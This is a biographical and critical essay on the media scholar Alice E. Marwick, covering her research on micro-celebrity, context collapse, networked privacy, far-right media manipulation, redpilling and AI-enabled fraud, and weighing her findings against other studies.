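# Alice E. Marwick: her career and research, from NYU media studies to research director at Data and Society

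## Education, Microsoft Research and Fordham, 1998 to 2016: status and privacy on social media

Alice E. Marwick is an American communication scholar who studies how people use social media and, more recently, artificial intelligence. She directs research at Data and Society, an independent nonprofit institute in New York that studies the social effects of data, automation and AI. She first became known for her studies of self-presentation and privacy online. Since 2016 she has worked mostly on disinformation and, in the last few years, on fraud that relies on AI tools.

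Marwick's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) and her later biography, *About Me*, agree on the dates of her earlier posts, and the biography supplies the present one:

- 2010 to 2012: postdoctoral researcher, Microsoft Research New England
- 2012 to 2016: assistant professor of communication and media studies, Fordham University, and from 2014 director of its McGannon Center for Communication Research
- 2016 to 2017: fellow, Data and Society
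- 2017 to 2024: assistant and then (from 2020) associate professor, University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where she co-founded the Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP) in 2019
- 2023 to 2024: visiting professor, Center for Information Technology Policy, Princeton University
- since September 2024: director of research, Data and Society, with a continuing research post at North Carolina

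### From the dot-com bust to a doctorate

Marwick graduated from Wellesley College in 1998 with a degree in political science and women's studies, then worked in the web industry in Seattle during the dot-com boom. After several of her employers closed or lost their funding, a master's degree looked like a good way to wait out the recession, and the University of Washington was in Seattle, where she already lived. Communication was a new field for her because Wellesley had not offered it as a major.

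Her 2005 master's thesis was about a change in how people could present themselves online. On Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, and in MUDs, text-only multiplayer worlds, people had invented characters and kept several going at once. Friendster and Myspace pushed them towards a single fixed profile. Marwick attributed the change to commerce, since the new sites existed to profit from their users. She has since said that what she expected came true, although Reddit and Discord again leave some room for pseudonyms.

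Marwick earned her doctorate in media, culture and communication at New York University in 2010. Faye Ginsburg, a media anthropologist, trained her in ethnography, which involves studying a group by spending long periods among its members. Marwick also worked with the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum and joined the Privacy Research Group that Nissenbaum set up at the law school.

Nearly all of Marwick's research since then has been qualitative. She uses interviews, observation and close reading to learn what people do and why. She is less interested in ten thousand posts under a hashtag than in what taking part means to the people who post, and how it fits into the rest of their lives. These methods seldom let her say how common a practice is. Her research is also sociotechnical, which means she studies a technology together with the people who build it, use it and live with its effects.

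### Silicon Valley and *Status Update*

For her dissertation, Marwick did fieldwork in the San Francisco technology scene from 2007 to 2010. According to Wellesley Magazine, she interviewed people at start-ups and well-known companies, from executives to low-level workers. She also talked to technology reporters and went to parties, meet-ups and conferences. She chose this scene because its members were using social media in ways that most others had not yet taken up. Yale University Press published the dissertation as a book in 2013, titled *Status Update: Celebrity, Publicity, and Branding in the Social Media Age*. The book added new interviews and an extra chapter, according to *Book*, an Experientia blog post from the time.

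Much of the book concerns micro-celebrity, an idea Marwick adopted from the internet researcher Theresa Senft. She credited Senft in her *Book announcement* (2013), an email to fellow scholars in which she also asked for Amazon reviews and called her own self-promotion participant observation. Celebrity in this sense is something a person does, with an audience of any size. The blog Marginal Utility, in *Alice Marwick's "Status Update" (chapters 1-4)* (2011), quoted the dissertation's definition, in which micro-celebrities think of their online contacts as an audience or fan base, work to keep that audience, and construct a self for others to consume. In Marwick's account, Twitter suited the practice well because it displayed status through follower numbers, retweets (other users passing a post on) and public replies.

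Marwick's chapter *Gender, Sexuality, and Social Media* (2013) opens with Julia Allison, who wrote a dating column for *Time Out New York* and barraged the gossip blog Gawker until it covered her social life. Allison was not a technologist, but she became a regular at technology parties in New York and San Francisco and appeared on the cover of *Wired*.

Self-branding is a more businesslike version of micro-celebrity, in which people market themselves as a company markets a product. In a review also titled *Status Update*, Buck describes Marwick's reading of the self-help authors Gary Vaynerchuk and Tim Ferriss, who advised people to find a passion, post about it and promote the posts until they had a career. Buck explains that a micro-celebrity is supposed to reveal private things that feel authentic, while a self-brander has to seem open without putting off customers. Marwick called the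 result an "edited self". She considered maintaining it emotional labour, because the person must monitor every post, build relationships and show some vulnerability, all to look natural. She concluded that self-branding benefits a few people, but its advocates offer it to everyone as the answer to insecure work.

Marwick had not set out to write about women, but the sexism was so egregious, she told Wellesley Magazine, that she had to. Women in the scene used the same techniques as men to get attention, and people judged them much more harshly for it. This was partly because people in the scene believed that it rewarded merit. Anyone who believes that will blame a woman for her lack of progress and overlook the missing mentors and the biases she met at school. When women did succeed, people said they had slept their way to the top or treated them as adjuncts to powerful men. Gerrard (2016),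 in *Book review*, points to another cause, the unwritten rules about what to post. Family, relationships and body issues counted as feminine subjects, and raising them lowered a person's status, so the advice to "be yourself" was safer for a man to follow.

Reviewers admired the portrait of the scene but disagreed about how widely its argument applied. Gerrard thought the feminist analysis was perhaps the book's key strength. Helsper (2014), in *Alice E. Marwick, Status Update*, expected the book to be an eye-opener for the industry but raised two strong objections. Marwick wanted to show that a small elite had built its own values into software, which then promoted inequality among its users. Helsper objected that the micro-celebrities Marwick followed did not run the big companies. The men who did were far more reclusive, and if designers' values shape design, theirs should be the ones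 that matter. Helsper also pointed out that the book contains no research on ordinary users, most of whom deal online with friends and relatives who would call them out for boasting. In her view, Marwick rejected the idea that technology determines what people do but ended up giving designers that power instead.

Fernandez (2015), in *Studying Up*, reached a similar conclusion from anthropology, where "studying up" means studying the powerful. Fernandez found little in Marwick's book about how programmers and engineers see their own work, and considered it an open question whether the Valley's outlook had "colonized the rest of us". These criticisms weaken the claim about everyone else but not the ethnography itself, even allowing for Gerrard's point that Marwick mostly relied on other scholars' research when she wrote about life outside the scene.

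### Twitter users and the people they imagine reading

Marwick was questioning ordinary users during the same years with danah boyd (who writes the name without capitals), then a researcher at Microsoft Research and later the founder of Data and Society. Their first large project together began in 2009, when Marwick was a doctoral intern at Microsoft. Twitter, then three years old, limited posts to 140 characters and let anyone follow a public account without being followed back. Users could see a list of their followers, but some followers never read a given post, and people who did not follow the account could read it too.

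In *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2010) used Twitter to ask users who they thought they were talking to. They posted the question to their own followers, many of whom passed it on. They also sent it to a sample of users from the site's public timeline, to some users with between 1,000 and 15,000 followers, and to the 249 individual people among the 300 most-followed accounts. Later they asked what makes someone seem authentic on Twitter and which subjects are out of bounds. They received 226 responses from 181 users.

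Marwick and boyd could not tell how many people had seen their questions, so the response rate is unknown. They wanted a range of views, and they say that they cannot measure how common each view was. Because they started with their own followers, they probably heard more from people who already thought a lot about the internet.

The answers varied. Many users named friends, though one meant the people she followed and another meant people she knew outside Twitter. Users with more than 100,000 followers tended to speak of fans or a community. Some users pictured an ideal reader who resembled themselves, such as "a fellow nerd". Others said they wrote for nobody, or only for themselves. The paper takes its title from a user who described tweeting as pure expression of the heart. Marwick and boyd call the readers a writer has in mind the *imagined audience*, and stress that these may be entirely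 different from the actual readers. They also suspect that the users who objected to the word "audience" were rejecting personal branding as fake. If so, some people who used the software had encountered the ethos of self-branding and rejected it, which is relevant to Helsper's doubt about *Status Update*.

The gap between imagined and actual readers matters more when different groups of readers mix. Offline they mostly stay apart, so people can behave one way in a job interview and another at trivia night in a bar. Twitter, according to the passage of the paper that InterPARES Trust reproduces, "flattens multiple audiences into one", which is called *context collapse*. Marwick and boyd add that users cannot vary their self-presentation when a site requires a single verifiable identity. Marwick had described the same narrowing in her master's thesis, and the paper adds its social consequences.

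Suppose a trainee accountant tweets one morning: "Two hours' sleep. Worth it." She means it as a joke for the friends who went to a concert with her, and they take it that way. Her mother worries that she is not looking after herself, and her manager, who is waiting for a set of figures, sees why they are late. In person she would have described the evening differently to each of them, without necessarily lying to anyone, but on Twitter they all read the same post. Locking the account does not help if she has accepted her mother and her manager as followers. She can word the post so that only her friends catch the reference, avoid the subject, or decide that writing what she feels matters more than who minds. Marwick and boyd found Twitter users doing versions of all of these.

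Marwick describes the paper as the first scholarly piece on context collapse. She and boyd acknowledge that the idea is older. Joshua Meyrowitz had argued in 1985 that television and radio removed the barriers between separate social situations, and they present "context collapse" as a term already in use. In her January 2024 CV, Marwick counted more than 5,200 citations of the paper and more than 1,950 of *Status Update*.

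### Teenagers and networked privacy

Much of what people learn about somebody online comes from that person's friends, relatives and former partners. Marwick studied this with boyd in their work on teenagers, which she joined while she was a postdoctoral researcher in Microsoft's Social Media Collective from 2010 to 2012.

*Networked privacy* (Marwick and boyd, 2014) draws on interviews with 166 teenagers aged 13 to 19 in 17 US states. The first 106 interviews, from 2006 to 2009, covered technology in general, and the other 60, in 2010 and 2011, focused on privacy. Community organisations helped recruit a varied group of 94 girls and 72 boys. Of the 166, 86 identified as white and 39 as Black or as biracial Black and white. Their parents' education ranged from high school or less to graduate degrees. Interviews lasted one to two hours. The researchers also took screenshots of the teenagers'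 profiles and visited school football games, megachurch services and fast-food restaurants to put the interviews in context.

They did not treat the sample as generalisable. They developed their theory while interviewing, coding transcripts and writing, so the interviews are the source of the idea of networked privacy, not an independent test of it.

The teenagers disagreed with commentators at the time, who often took heavy sharing as proof that young people did not care about privacy. A 17-year-old from North Carolina, who chose the name Waffles, said that every teenager wants privacy. An earlier draft, boyd and Marwick's *Social Privacy in Networked Publics* (2011), opens with Waffles's words. Many of the teenagers understood privacy as control over a situation: who is present, how those people see them, and what information gets out. Most of them worried less about governments and corporations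 than about parents, teachers, siblings and classmates.

Hunter, a 14-year-old in Washington, DC, used Facebook's settings to hide his posts about Pokémon and Zelda games from his cousins, who liked shooting games and mocked the ones popular among his school friends. He also relied on tone to show whom he was addressing. When he joked about school and his sister replied with an affectionate "Aw, baby bro", he was annoyed, because he thought the way he wrote made it obvious that he was not talking to her. Marwick and boyd stress that the settings worked only because Hunter was the sole link between his cousins and his school friends. If the two groups had been friends with each other, replies from one would have shown up in front of the other. Hunter could then only have dropped his cousins as friends or deleted their comments, and either would have caused offence.

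Ramón, a 17-year-old soccer player in North Carolina, hoped for a college scholarship and befriended university coaches on Facebook so that they would see him as a thoughtful, all-American athlete. His friend Matthew used the site for crude jokes. Matthew added only people from his own circle, but his settings let friends of friends, including Ramón's coaches, see his posts. The coaches could judge Ramón by Matthew's jokes, and Ramón could not change Matthew's settings.

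American law and most software treat personal information as something each person owns and controls. Courts ask whether an individual had a reasonable expectation that the government would leave him alone, and websites let users choose who may see what. Nissenbaum had already improved on this approach with her theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting where someone disclosed it. If a patient tells his doctor that he has HIV and the doctor mentions it to her wife over dinner, she violates the norms of the medical setting. Marwick and boyd accept this theory but object that it depends on people knowing what setting they are in, which is often hard to tell on Facebook. They propose *networked privacy*, the idea that what others know about a person depends on other people and on technical systems, so no individual can control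 it alone.

### Who loses most

The paper appeared in 2014, when Marwick was at Fordham. She next asked whether the loss of control harms everyone equally. From 2015 to 2016 she and boyd held a $57,431 grant from the Digital Trust Foundation to study privacy and socioeconomic status. Marwick eventually answered the question in her second book, *The Private is Political: Networked Privacy in Social Media* (2023), where she argues that privacy violations disproportionately affect people already marginalised for their gender identity, race, sexuality or poverty.

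Marwick's argument starts from her research on teenagers. If information about people leaks through their connections and through companies' data-gathering, some leakage is unavoidable, but the damage differs from person to person. Suppose that a friend tags two men in a photograph taken at a gay bar. The tag does not harm the one who is openly gay, but the other may lose his family's support or his job, even if both use the same privacy settings. Some people also start with less privacy than others because institutions routinely deny it to them. Marwick drew on interviews and focus groups to show that even heavy users of social media put steady effort into protecting themselves. She calls this effort "privacy work" and argues that it cannot keep up with the modern internet, which she calls a "violation machine", so protection has to be collective.

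Individual choice and consent still matter. People decide what to post, Hunter's settings worked, and a theory that calls violations inevitable could discourage people from taking precautions that work. Marwick's two papers with the internet researcher Eszter Hargittai, from 2016 and 2019, give this worry some support, since the people they studied tended to regard violations as inevitable. But those people still did what they could to limit the damage. Marwick's claim also leaves room for individual choice. In a talk abstract, *Alice Marwick*, she writes that it is "not enough to simply avoid posting", which doesn't imply that what people post makes no difference. Ramón's case supports her, because the choice that would have solved his problem was Matthew's to make.

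Networked privacy still depends on individual consent as a standard, even where the individual lacks the means to enforce it. The tag in the bar wronged the man in the photograph because he did not agree to it. The theory also doesn't settle what should happen when two people in one photograph want different things. It makes a good case that settings and consent forms protect people badly, but offers less guidance on what rule should replace them. Because the evidence is qualitative, it can show how a violation harms a marginalised person, but not how much greater the harm is than for others.

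Marwick also directed Fordham's McGannon Center from 2014 to 2016. She gave it a new mission statement, remodelled its rooms and ran its annual book award, which in 2015 went to Simone Browne's *Dark Matters*, a study of the surveillance of Black people. She also founded a lecture series on technology and society. Sam Woolley, then at the University of Washington, spoke there in the autumn of 2015 about the use of automated accounts to manipulate public opinion. A year later Marwick was a fellow at Data and Society and was studying media manipulation herself.

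## Disinformation research at Data and Society and the University of North Carolina, 2016 to 2024

Marwick came to Data and Society as a fellow in 2016 with little interest in journalism or political communication. A small team there was watching far-right forums before the presidential election and had noticed stories moving from the forums into mainstream news. She joined the team and later ran it. By June 2017, according to Data and Society's *Databites 100 Series* (2017), she was leading the organization's Media Manipulation project and about to move to North Carolina.

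She already knew part of this world from the mid-2000s, when men's rights activists, who believe society discriminates against men, harassed friends of hers who wrote feminist blogs. At Fordham she had also received a small grant to study why people harass women online.

### Who manipulated the news, and how

The project's best-known publication, *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online*, appeared in May 2017. In it, Marwick and Becca Lewis, then a graduate student, set out to explain how far-right groups got their stories into the American press. Much of what they describe is disinformation, false or misleading material that people spread on purpose.

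The report has no methods section. Marwick and Lewis quote posts from anonymous message boards and otherwise rely on press reports and other scholars' studies. On 8chan, a board that attracted people who found the older 4chan too strict, one user shared a flowchart of supposed contradictions in liberal thought and asked for comments. Another replied that it was too wordy and should be short, so that readers would absorb it before they could reject it, and funny, so that they would remember it. Users also swapped books by Marshall McLuhan, the media theorist, and Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations. The posts show that some people were planning propaganda and coaching each other, but not how many did so or how often it worked.

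Marwick and Lewis describe a loose group that often quarrelled. It included trolls, who provoke strangers for fun, and veterans of Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. It also included the "alt-right", which had given white nationalism a new name and a style borrowed from internet jokes, and the "manosphere", a set of blogs and forums for men's rights activists and self-described pick-up artists. Conspiracy theorists and partisan news sites such as Breitbart were also part of it. Politicians, above all Donald Trump, passed the group's claims on to millions. Many of these people disliked feminism, immigration and "political correctness", and they borrowed each other's tactics.

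Some wanted to spread an ideology and some wanted money. Teenagers in a Macedonian town ran fake American news sites and said they favoured Trump only because stories supporting him earned more from advertising. Others wanted attention and status, which Marwick had studied among technology workers for *Status Update*. Milo Yiannopoulos, a Breitbart writer, built a personal brand on outrage that led to a $250,000 book deal, which the publisher later cancelled. Even on anonymous boards, users could signal their standing through slang and in-jokes.

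To explain how stories spread, Marwick and Lewis borrow an idea from the marketer Ryan Holiday, "trading up the chain". Someone plants a juicy story with a small outlet that lacks the staff to check it. If it draws readers, bigger outlets follow. Rose, in *Alice Marwick on Misinformation, Disinformation, and Trolls*, reports the fuller sequence that Marwick gave in a talk in October 2017:

1. Users of 4chan and 8chan post ideas anonymously and choose some to promote.
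2. They take these to Twitter and Facebook, where they flood hashtags to get the story listed as trending.
3. Breitbart and similar sites pick it up.
4. Fox News and other large right-wing outlets repeat the biggest stories without checking them.
5. The rest of the press feels obliged to respond.

Even critical coverage helps the people who started the story, because it tells the public that the subject matters. Hillary Clinton gave the alt-right new prominence in August 2016 when she condemned it by name in a speech. Marwick and Lewis add that the press can hardly correct a false story once it is popular. They leave open how journalists should cover groups like the alt-right without promoting them.

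One of their cases began in November 2015, when Andrew Anglin, editor of the neo-Nazi site *The Daily Stormer*, told his readers to create Facebook pages for "White Student Unions" at universities across the United States and then alert local news outlets. The unions did not exist, but local outlets reported on them, although some said it was unclear whether the groups existed outside Facebook. *USA Today* ran the story without scepticism. By the time an anonymous writer on the blogging site Medium exposed the hoax, it was a national controversy covered by *The Washington Post*, among others. Anglin denied direct involvement and, like Breitbart, insisted that the groups were real.

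Anglin got free publicity and showed his followers that he could fool reporters. No real unions formed on those campuses. The case is good evidence that the trick could work on a newsroom, but it provides little evidence about the effect on the public and none that any reader became more sympathetic to his views.

The report made Marwick known outside her field. *Foreign Policy* listed her among its Global Thinkers of 2017, and by January 2024 the report had more than 1,400 citations, according to her CV. Data and Society's 2018 guide for journalists, *Oxygen of Amplification*, drew on the report to explain how "alt-right" had become a label for such different people.

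### How much the forums mattered

Marwick and Lewis say that nobody can measure how much media manipulation affected the 2016 election, but they argue that far-right messages "may have had a significant effect" on which subjects the press covered. They also cite Whitney Phillips, Jessica Beyer and Gabriella Coleman, scholars of trolling who doubted the popular story that 4chan and the alt-right had put Trump in the White House. The three thought this story overstated the power of a very small number of people and played down broader social trends.

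In *Network Propaganda* (2018), Benkler, Faris and Roberts had the data to support a stronger version of that doubt. They analysed very large collections of news stories, the links between them, and how often people shared them on Twitter and Facebook. They did find a "propaganda pipeline" from the fringe to large outlets, and traced one story through it almost hour by hour.

In October 2016 WikiLeaks released emails that Russian agents had stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. One was an invitation to a "spirit cooking" dinner with the performance artist Marina Abramović. On 3 November the far-right blogger Mike Cernovich presented it as evidence of an occult sex ritual. The same day Cassandra Fairbanks, a reporter for the Russian outlet Sputnik, published two posts on another site, one on Abramović's performances and one on claims from Reddit and Twitter that food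 words in the emails were code for child abuse. WikiLeaks tweeted the first post at 1 a.m. on 4 November. The conspiracy site Infowars combined all this material into a story, which the widely read link site *Drudge Report* promoted at 8:19. The Fox News host Sean Hannity tweeted his own version at 11:50.

This is close to the route Marwick described in her talk. But Benkler and colleagues conclude that such efforts did not decide the election or supply its main themes, which were immigration, Islam, and Clinton's emails and family foundation. Leading media outlets and politicians spread those themes. Even the false claims linking the Clintons to child abuse, which many people associate with internet forums, reached far more people through Fox News stories in May 2016. "Pizzagate", the theory that placed an abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria, is one of Marwick and Lewis's main cases. Benkler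 and colleagues found that it reached Infowars but spread little further.

Benkler and his colleagues argue that the pipeline works only when someone like Hannity is willing to cooperate. They found that Americans on the right mostly followed right-wing outlets, which lost little by publishing a falsehood that suited their audience, while other outlets had more to lose. Benkler summarised this split in a 2018 interview in The Monkey Cage, headlined *Blame Fox, not Facebook, for fake news*.

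The White Student Union hoax doesn't fit this neatly, since *USA Today* and local newsrooms fell for it without help from Fox. Outlets with an incentive to check facts can still miss a fake that looks like ordinary campus news. But a brief controversy over some Facebook pages is much smaller than a campaign theme, and *Network Propaganda* has the better evidence on the larger question. Marwick and Lewis could show how people on a forum planted a story, but could not compare its reach with that of a subject Fox covered for months.

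Marwick and Lewis had relied on an earlier study by Benkler's group when they described right-wing media as a separate system, and like that group, they held that far-right ideas would have stayed obscure without help from larger outlets. Benkler and colleagues, in turn, thank the participants in a May 2017 Data and Society workshop for criticism that improved the book.

### The centre at Chapel Hill

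Marwick joined the University of North Carolina in 2017, in the same semester as Deen Freelon, who studies politics on social media. She kept meeting him and Daniel Kreiss, a political communication scholar at the university, at conferences on disinformation. Since they were all working on the same problem at the same university, it seemed sensible to raise money together. The fourth founder was Zeynep Tufekci, a professor of information science and later a *New York Times* columnist. All four believed that academics should write for the public as well as for journals.

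The university announced the Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP) on 22 July 2019. Marwick's CV lists three founding grants, which come to $6.35 million:

- Knight Foundation, $5,000,000, September 2019 to June 2024
- Luminate Group, $750,000, September 2019 to August 2022
- William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, $600,000, August 2019 to June 2022

The Knight money came from a programme of nearly $50 million for research on technology and democracy, according to UNC College of Arts and Sciences' *New Carolina research center to address 21st century questions on digital information*. Luminate gave another $250,000 for November 2022 to December 2024, with Marwick as lead investigator. Hewlett renewed its support in 2022.

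CITAP's policy, set out in *Funding and Support*, is not to take core funding from organisations its researchers may study. Individual researchers may accept company money for a particular project if it does not limit the research, and Facebook funded one on political identity. The policy keeps the centre's core budget independent of companies it may study, but some researchers might still want to criticise a company that has funded them.

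CITAP has outlasted its founding grants. In August 2025, CITAP (2025) announced a joint statement with the University of Tübingen on AI governance and democracy. But its emphasis is changing. In *Give*, an appeal to donors that was online in mid-2026, CITAP says it will align research with teaching and asks for money for undergraduate courses, campus events and student travel. The end of its largest grant in 2024 may explain the change, although CITAP does not give that as the reason. The list of project funders in CITAP's *About Us* has no entry after 2022. Marwick has kept a research post at the centre since leaving for Data and Society, and in September 2024 Kreiss, speaking for the centre, said it looked forward to working with her in her new job.

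### Critical disinformation studies

At CITAP, Marwick began to argue that her field had defined its subject badly. In 2021 she and Rachel Kuo, a postdoctoral researcher, published the essay *Critical Disinformation Studies: History, Power, and Politics*, and the centre issued a syllabus under the same name. Data and Society (2024) credited the project with setting the agenda for bringing race and other inequalities of power into the study of disinformation.

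Marwick wants researchers to ask whom a falsehood harms and whom it benefits, and to trace its history, because many false stories reuse racist or misogynist ones that have circulated in America for centuries. The approach rejects the idea that disinformation is a new, politically neutral fault in social media that better moderation could repair. She objects that people who explain it this way keep retelling Facebook's failures.

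The 2017 report discusses a picture Trump tweeted in July 2016, which showed Clinton beside a six-pointed star, on a background of banknotes, with the words "Most Corrupt Candidate Ever!" The tweet was deleted within two hours, and a version with a circle instead of the star was posted from his account. Reporters traced the original image to an openly antisemitic Twitter account. A researcher interested only in platforms would ask how it travelled from that account to Trump's 9.5 million followers. A researcher in critical disinformation studies would also ask why a star and a pile of money meant anything to the people who saw them. The answer lies in old stories about Jewish control of finance, which would have remained even if the antisemitic account had been removed.

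Marwick and seven graduate students later applied the approach to Drag Queen Story Hour, where drag performers read to children. They looked for historical antecedents of the false stories behind the panic over the events.

The approach helps explain why people readily accept some lies and not others. It also blurs the definition of disinformation, which is supposed to be deliberate, because many people who repeat an old stereotype believe it. If the term covers every false story that supports an unequal society, researchers will find it hard to say what it excludes or whether disinformation has increased.

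It also invites the charge of political bias. CITAP lists a commitment to justice among its values and says it advocates for marginalised communities. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether its researchers would look as hard for falsehoods that help those causes. Nearly all the manipulators in the 2017 report are on the right, though Marwick and Lewis included a few examples from the left, such as the activists who spread a misleading claim that Trump's administration would charge protesters as terrorists. Marwick replied more directly in *False Equivalencies*, an article she wrote with Freelon and Kreiss for *Science* in 2020. They objected to treating online activism on the left and right as mirror images.

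The best support for that reply comes from *Network Propaganda*, in which Benkler and colleagues measured both sides of the American news system and found that falsehoods spread more easily on the right. Marwick's own research could not have established this, because a researcher who picks cases from far-right forums will find far-right manipulation. The finding justifies her choice of subject for the years around 2016, but it doesn't show what a study of another country or period would find.

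Benkler and colleagues also warned against exaggeration. Writing about Russian propaganda, they argued that overstating its influence could itself damage public trust, which was one of the propagandists' aims. Marwick had her own doubts about where the field was heading. In 2023 she co-edited a journal issue of twelve articles called *What Comes After Disinformation Studies?*

### Redpilling

People in far-right movements describe coming to believe the movement's ideas as "taking the red pill", after the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill lets the hero see that his world is an illusion. Marwick and Lewis found that the supposed truth varied with the group. Men's rights activists believed that men are the oppressed sex, and white supremacists believed that Jews secretly run society.

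Their 2017 report already described redpilling as a gradual process. A man who uses ethnic slurs as a joke for two or three months may become more receptive to people who mean them. *The Daily Stormer* published dozens of images every Monday for its readers to share, and some were mild enough to appeal to people who would have rejected open Nazism. But the report also used the phrase "conditioning young men", as if redpilling were something that propagandists did to them.

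Marwick later questioned that way of talking. In 2020 she won a $200,000 Andrew Carnegie fellowship for *Redpills and Radicalization*, a project that, according to the UNC Department of Communication, critically examines the idea of "online radicalization". She spent long periods reading groups on Telegram, a messaging service, and watching conspiracy videos on TikTok, work she considered more depressing than dangerous. When Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, she found that the groups she followed about QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, were full of praise for Vladimir Putin.

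Marwick wrote *Mountains of Evidence* with Katherine Furl, a graduate student. The article, which was in press in January 2024, treats redpilling as a process and a "sociotechnical effect" of disinformation, one that depends on people and their communities as well as on the technology.

Marwick compares joining the far right to joining any other online community. Newcomers learn what earns respect and what gets them into trouble, and in time they adopt the group's outlook. Researchers have studied this kind of socialisation for decades, and Marwick sees no reason why it should work very differently for extremists than for fashion bloggers. Many people blame algorithms instead, claiming that sites such as YouTube radicalise viewers by recommending ever more extreme videos. Marwick thinks such explanations are too simple.

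Both accounts can be partly true, since a recommendation may lead someone to a group whose members then persuade them. Marwick's fieldwork is well suited to studying what happens inside the group. But an observer in a Telegram channel mostly sees the people who stayed, not those who watched the same videos and lost interest, so the fieldwork cannot show how often exposure leads to belief or how much the algorithm contributed.

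Marwick wrote about redpilling for *Slate* in May 2022, days after a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. That year she also gave a written statement to the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The University of North Carolina awarded her its Hettleman Prize in 2021, and she was a visiting professor at Princeton from 2023 to 2024. In 2024 *The Private is Political* won a book award from the American Political Science Association.

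Marwick has not yet finished a book on how people come to hold fringe beliefs, with the working title *Down the Rabbit Hole*. Its subjects include violent racists, believers in conspiracy theories and people who think the Earth is flat. For the book she has added interviews to her online fieldwork, which should let her ask believers how they came to their views, although people do not always remember accurately what changed their minds.

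## Research director at Data and Society since September 2024: AI fraud and government use of AI

In September 2024 Marwick gave up a tenured post at North Carolina to direct research at the institute where she had once studied media manipulation. Data and Society announced the appointment on 11 September. She had advised the institute since her fellowship, and her new duties were to make its research broader and more rigorous, mentor its researchers and find new ways to reach the public. According to her biography, Marwick also sits on the senior leadership team and oversees four programmes:

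- AI on the Ground, which uses social science to assess AI systems and inform their design and regulation
- AI Civics, a public education programme
- Labor Futures, on how technology changes work
- Trustworthy Infrastructures, on how communities respond to technology that others impose on them

Data and Society launched its newest project, AI Civics, with the Digital Public Library of America in May 2026 (Data and Society, 2026). Meg Young, an AI governance researcher, leads it. The project followed a sold-out series of talks on AI at the New York Public Library in 2025.

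Marwick leads a research theme called Democracy in the Age of AI. According to Data and Society's *Democracy in the Age of AI*, it covers disinformation, the political economy of AI, and scams. Scams fit the theme because they can damage public trust as well as take people's money. She remains a research associate professor at Chapel Hill and a senior researcher at CITAP there.

The institute says that technology policy must rest on empirical evidence, but it also has a political aim. In an announcement by Data and Society (2025), executive director Janet Haven said its new strategy was to "shift power away from the tech industry and tech oligarchs" and towards communities and movements that see ungoverned technology as a threat. An institute with that aim can still produce sound research, but it is likely to look harder for harms than for benefits.

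### How AI changes a scam

Marwick's main research subject at Data and Society is fraud. On 21 May 2025 the institute published *ScamGPT*, a primer she wrote with Lana Swartz of the University of Virginia and Kate Larson. *ScamGPT* defines a scam as fraud in which someone deceives a victim into willingly sending money or sharing personal information. Marwick has since described the primer as basically a literature review, so its figures come from other people's research.

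Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, makes several parts of a scam cheaper. It can write a fake bank email without the spelling mistakes that used to give fakes away. It translates well enough for scammers to approach people whose language they don't speak. It can also produce dozens of websites and posts that seem to confirm each other, and gather background on a target. Sood (2026), in *AI can turn your Instagram posts into scam that know a little*, reported new research in which AI did much of this background research.

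Scammers use AI for both mass scams and carefully targeted ones. In 2023, Facebook users saw deepfakes (convincing AI-made videos of a real person) of Elon Musk promoting a fake trading platform called Quantum AI. The videos drew tens of thousands of views, and the scammers needed only a few viewers to pay. At the engineering firm Arup, criminals targeted one employee. He was suspicious of an email until he joined a video call and saw what looked like senior colleagues. He sent the criminals HK$200 million, about US$25 million, in 15 transfers.

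Journalists prefer cases like Arup, but Swartz and colleagues think dull scams matter at least as much because they reach far more people. Callers have cloned a relative's voice to fake a kidnapping, and one family lost $750 that way. Still, according to the *Computer Says Maybe* podcast episode "Gotcha! ScamGPT w/ Lana Swartz & Alice Marwick", listeners probably won't get such a call.

The primer divides a scam into four stages. One of its invented victims, a divorced sales manager of 55 called Darryl, goes through all of them:

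1. **Hook:** Darryl meets "Sarah" on a dating site.
2. **Trust:** They message regularly, and a video call of a few minutes convinces him that she is real. Her face is a live deepfake.
3. **Pressure:** Sarah says she earns money from cryptocurrency and sends him a link to a trading app. His first investments seem to do well. When he tries to withdraw the money, the app demands $250 in taxes.
4. **Exit:** Darryl pays, the app keeps his money frozen, and Sarah disappears.

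Only the video call depends on new technology. Swindlers were already doing the rest, so the primer calls AI a "force multiplier" for old methods. The person playing Sarah may also be a trafficking victim. Swartz and colleagues cite a *WIRED* review of police and court cases, which found that criminal groups had trafficked 200,000 people to scam compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and elsewhere over five years.

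### Who falls for it

The US Federal Trade Commission found that adults under 60 were more likely than older people to report losing money to fraud, although older people reported losing more overall. Fraud warnings tend to focus on the elderly. Technical skill doesn't guarantee protection either. Lilah Jones, who worked in sales at Google, was about to buy a house when she received wiring instructions for the down payment in an email that seemed to come from the title company. She called the company to check, heard nothing back that day and sent $130,000 to a scammer.

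The primer looks for the causes of fraud in people's circumstances. Gig workers have to deal with strangers whom platforms vet badly. Immigrants must navigate unfamiliar official systems, and people without bank accounts can't reverse a card payment. Swartz and colleagues also blame an economy in which sports betting, meme coins and multi-level marketing are normal, because fraudulent offers no longer look very different from legal ones. As in *The Private is Political*, Marwick argues that a risk everyone faces most harms people who already have little protection.

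That is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from older kinds of fraud. Swartz and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little research on who is most vulnerable to AI-enabled scams, and that some scams in the primer may not involve AI. Nothing in their account of Jones's case suggests that the scammer used AI.

It is also hard to say how much AI has added to the total. *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) reports an FBI figure of more than $893 million lost to AI-related crime in the United States in 2025. That is less than a tenth of the $10 billion that Americans reported losing to all fraud in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different agencies and years, and victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the message that fooled them. Deloitte's much-quoted figure of up to $40 billion in American losses by 2027 is a forecast.

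Swartz and colleagues weigh defences by individuals, companies and governments. They found very little evidence that individual measures work, such as learning the warning signs or agreeing on a family password for emergency calls, and relying on these measures shifts the blame to victims. Companies can use software to spot deepfakes or unusual payments, but software won't stop a romance scam victim who keeps paying after friends and the bank have warned him, and existing fraud checks already cause problems for vulnerable customers. Governments can change the law, although the primer has little information about which laws work.

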